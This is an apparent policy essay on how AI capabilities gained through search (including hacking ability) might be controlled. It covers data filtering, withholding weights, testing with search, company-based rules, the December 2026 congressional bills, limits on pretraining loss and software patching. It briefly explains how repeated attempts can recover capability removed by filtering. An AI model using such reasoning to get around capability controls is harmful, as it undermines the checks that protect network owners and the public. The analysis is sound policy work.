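A developer can't recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them. But beforehand, it can withhold the weights, release them only after defenders have had time to prepare, or remove dangerous material from the training data.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried the last of these with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

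Filtering doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since the previous model. Hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep.

Search could also recover some of the capability that filtering removed. If attempts were independent and each had an 81% chance of success, at least one of two attempts would succeed 96% of the time, which is better than one attempt by the unfiltered model. Real failures aren't that independent, because the model may lack a fact it needs and keep failing for the same reason. But the person running the search can supply missing facts. AlphaEvolve, for example, lets users put research papers and other background into its prompts.

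Data filtering may work better where the knowledge is harder to replace, but the Kimi scores, which come from one model and one kind of test, are not evidence about biology.

Moonshot announced the model on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. A gap like this lets a developer sell access and watch for misuse before it releases the weights, which it can't undo, but twelve days is very short for this. If the best open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, defenders get much more warning from the closed models than from the delay between a model's announcement and the release of its weights.

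Withholding model weights would be the most effective control on small searches if every developer did it, but one company withholding them achieves little when another releases a model that is almost as good.

### Testing a model together with a search

Developers and governments can test whether a model is dangerous before its release, however little compute it took to train. To detect dangers that come from search, these tests have to give the model the tools, memory and number of attempts that a determined user could provide. In AISI's tests, some hacking abilities appeared only with budgets of tens of millions of tokens, so tests with smaller budgets would have missed them.

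A simple calculation shows how badly a small test can mislead. If a model has a chance p of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose p is one in 10,000. A test with 100 attempts would reveal the ability only about 1% of the time. With the 25,600 attempts of a TTT-Discover run, the chance of at least one success is 92%, without counting any benefit from learning or reusing earlier solutions.

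Testing with search needn't be prohibitively expensive. At $500 a problem, running TTT-Discover on 100 test tasks would cost $50,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model. But OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem, and no developer could spend that much on every task. Testers would have to run a few very large searches and use smaller ones to estimate what large searches would achieve on the other tasks. Such estimates are risky when an ability appears suddenly.

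If the developer plans to release the model's weights, testers should also let the search update those weights, because anyone who downloads the model can do the same. Even a thorough test goes out of date when somebody invents a better search method. The developer of a closed model can then repeat the test and restrict access if the result is worse, whereas the developer of an open model can only publish a warning.

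Outside testing was becoming more common in late 2026. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor might learn much about search by running large searches on an unreleased model, but probably not by only reading the company's safety report.

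### Rules for companies instead of models

A law can put duties on a company based on its revenue or research spending, regardless of how much compute went into a particular model. These duties could cover failed experiments, internal searches and unreleased systems. They suit the search for better training methods particularly well, because the danger comes from the whole research programme, and each training run may look ordinary on its own.

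The Washington group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed requiring companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Officials could then learn that a company was automating its research before the results appeared in a product, but disclosure alone would not slow the research or make it safer.

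Several American proposals use company size to decide which developers to regulate. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft called the Great American AI Act, whose duties for large developers start at $500 million in gross revenue. California and New York use the same figure. A high threshold spares small companies expensive legal work, but it also exempts a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. Anthropic's framework, described in the previous section, addresses this gap by adding a test based on research spending.

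No revenue or spending test would cover a hobbyist searching on an open-weight model. A foreign government's secret project wouldn't submit to one either.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

By the first week of December, there were three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in how much they would require of developers.

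| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who would evaluate models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main requirement | Meet federal safety standards before internal or external use | Get approval before release | Follow the evaluation system, with no binding federal safety standards |
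| Direct limits on automated AI research | Yes | No | No |

All three target frontier developers. In a November statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as setting requirements for "frontier labs", with civil penalties for violations. Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to the most advanced and most dangerous AI development.

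Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act after it was introduced in July, but its coverage was clearest in the July version. That text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act*, provides for federal oversight of both developing and deploying frontier AI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) adds that a developer's duties would depend on its size, and quotes one sponsor saying that only a handful of companies would have them.

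None of this suggests that the bills would impose duties on someone who runs a search using a downloaded model. They could affect that person only by changing which models developers release.

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address the other two routes. Its tests would come before a company used a model internally, so the Act would cover a powerful system even if the company never put it on the market. EU duties begin when a developer puts the model on the European market.

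The bill's limits on automated research are also new. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or what goes into developing them. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research and development.

A limit on "inputs" could cover the compute used for experiments, which is normally left out when only the final training run is counted. A limit on capability growth would apply whether the improvement came from more chips, a better algorithm or an evolutionary search. But officials would need a reliable measure of capability, and companies would have a reason to score low on it. Officials might also find it hard to say how much human oversight is meaningful when people approve thousands of changes they barely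 have time to read.

Amodei proposes five principles for legislation, two of which would slow AI development. One is speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people. The other is a slower pace at the frontier as a whole. The remaining three are risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Lifland and colleagues define pacing by when AI above a chosen level of capability appears, which would count gains from search as well as from training.

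The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, which would give companies a reason to control their own agents. Liability is less clearly useful when somebody downloads a model and deliberately searches for a way to attack a network, because the user intended the harm.

The commerce secretary could halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is a serious weakness. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, it will fall nearly fifteenfold in that time. Training a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP today would then take about 7 × 10^24, less than the EU threshold. Open-weight models that trail closed ones by a few months would also have caught up with today's closed models well before the rules began.

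Congress hasn't passed any of the three. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and Beyer said in November that they were still seeking advice on the text. None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act could remain in force. The earlier draft that Roll Call described in June would have overridden state laws for three years.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

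The limits that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed, mentioned in the previous section, would depend partly on pretraining loss. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the test contains N tokens, then

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Companies could agree not to train a model whose loss on a particular set of text was below some level. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 13.5% would have a loss of 2, and raising the probability to 16.5% would lower the loss to about 1.8.

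A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on FLOP because it still caps the model's performance when training methods improve. If methods become six times as efficient in a year, a company that stays at 10^26 FLOP can end up with a model that would have needed 6 × 10^26 FLOP by its old methods. Under a limit on loss, the company would reach the permitted level with less compute and would have to stop there.

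But pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning (see the previous section). It is also hard to compare across companies, because it depends on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens. A developer could also leave a model poor at predicting the agreed test text while making it very good at programming or biology.

Such a limit would probably lead companies to put more effort into search. A company that couldn't improve its model with more pretraining would still have its chips and researchers, and the obvious places to use them would be reinforcement learning and inference. It could then train the model on the best results of its searches, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search, and this later training wouldn't count towards the pretraining loss.

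A loss limit would still restrain search by limiting how capable the starting model could be. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, a weak model wrote much worse programs than a strong one, even when the weak model learned during the search. Gains from repeated attempts also usually flatten out. A loss limit might therefore slow overall progress while increasing the share that comes from search. Regulators would need to combine it with capability tests or limits on research compute to avoid leaving a large gap.

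The limit might not apply to evolution from scratch. An evolved robot controller, for example, might have no pretraining loss to measure, because it never learned to predict text.

### Fixing software before someone attacks it

Fixing a software flaw protects against every attack that depends on that flaw, whether the attacker used evolutionary search, a downloaded language model or no AI at all. Defenders can run the same searches as attackers, and they can usually also read their own source code and pay for closed models.

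Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, of which defenders find and fix 80 and attackers find 50. If the two searches are independent, about ten of the attackers' 50 will still be open. If both sides use similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defenders if they search first, but the attackers may need only one that the defenders missed.

Once a flaw is found, somebody still has to write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and then every user has to install it. A large website may install it within hours, but the owner of an old router or a hospital machine may never do so. Open-weight models trail at hacking by six to seven months, which is useful only if most repairs reach users in that time.

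Some repairs require replacing a standard rather than fixing one program. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography standards after new disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. Such a change affects a huge number of programs and devices, so it is likely to take much longer than an ordinary repair.

Governments could speed this up by paying for searches for flaws in widely used software that no rich company maintains, and by giving defenders early access to strong closed models. These measures would not reduce dangers outside computing. Nobody can protect the world's population from a new pathogen as quickly as developers can patch software, so controls on biological materials and laboratories matter more for that threat.

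### Which controls work against which route

| Control | Evolution from scratch | Search on an existing model | Search for better training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Strong, because it needs so many chips | Very weak, apart from slowing new open-weight models | Partial, by limiting experiments in restricted countries |
| Cloud customer checks | Strong for large rented jobs | Very weak, because the jobs are small | Partial, but not for developers that own their chips |
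| Monitoring by companies that sell access | None | Useful for closed models, none for downloaded ones | Weak, because developers mostly monitor themselves |
| Withholding weights | None | Strong before release, none afterwards | Weak, because a company can still use the model itself |
| Filtering training data | None, because there is no such data | Partial, and search may undo some of it | None |
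| Tests with large search budgets | Useful once there is a system to test | Useful, especially before release | Useful for the finished model, however few FLOP it took |
| Company-based rules, including the SAFE AI Act | Strong if a covered company does it | Cover the developer but not an outside user | Strong inside covered companies |
| Limits on pretraining loss | None | None directly, though they hold back new base models | Partial, because they miss gains from later training |
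| Faster software repair | Helps against hacking only | Helps against hacking only | Helps against hacking only |
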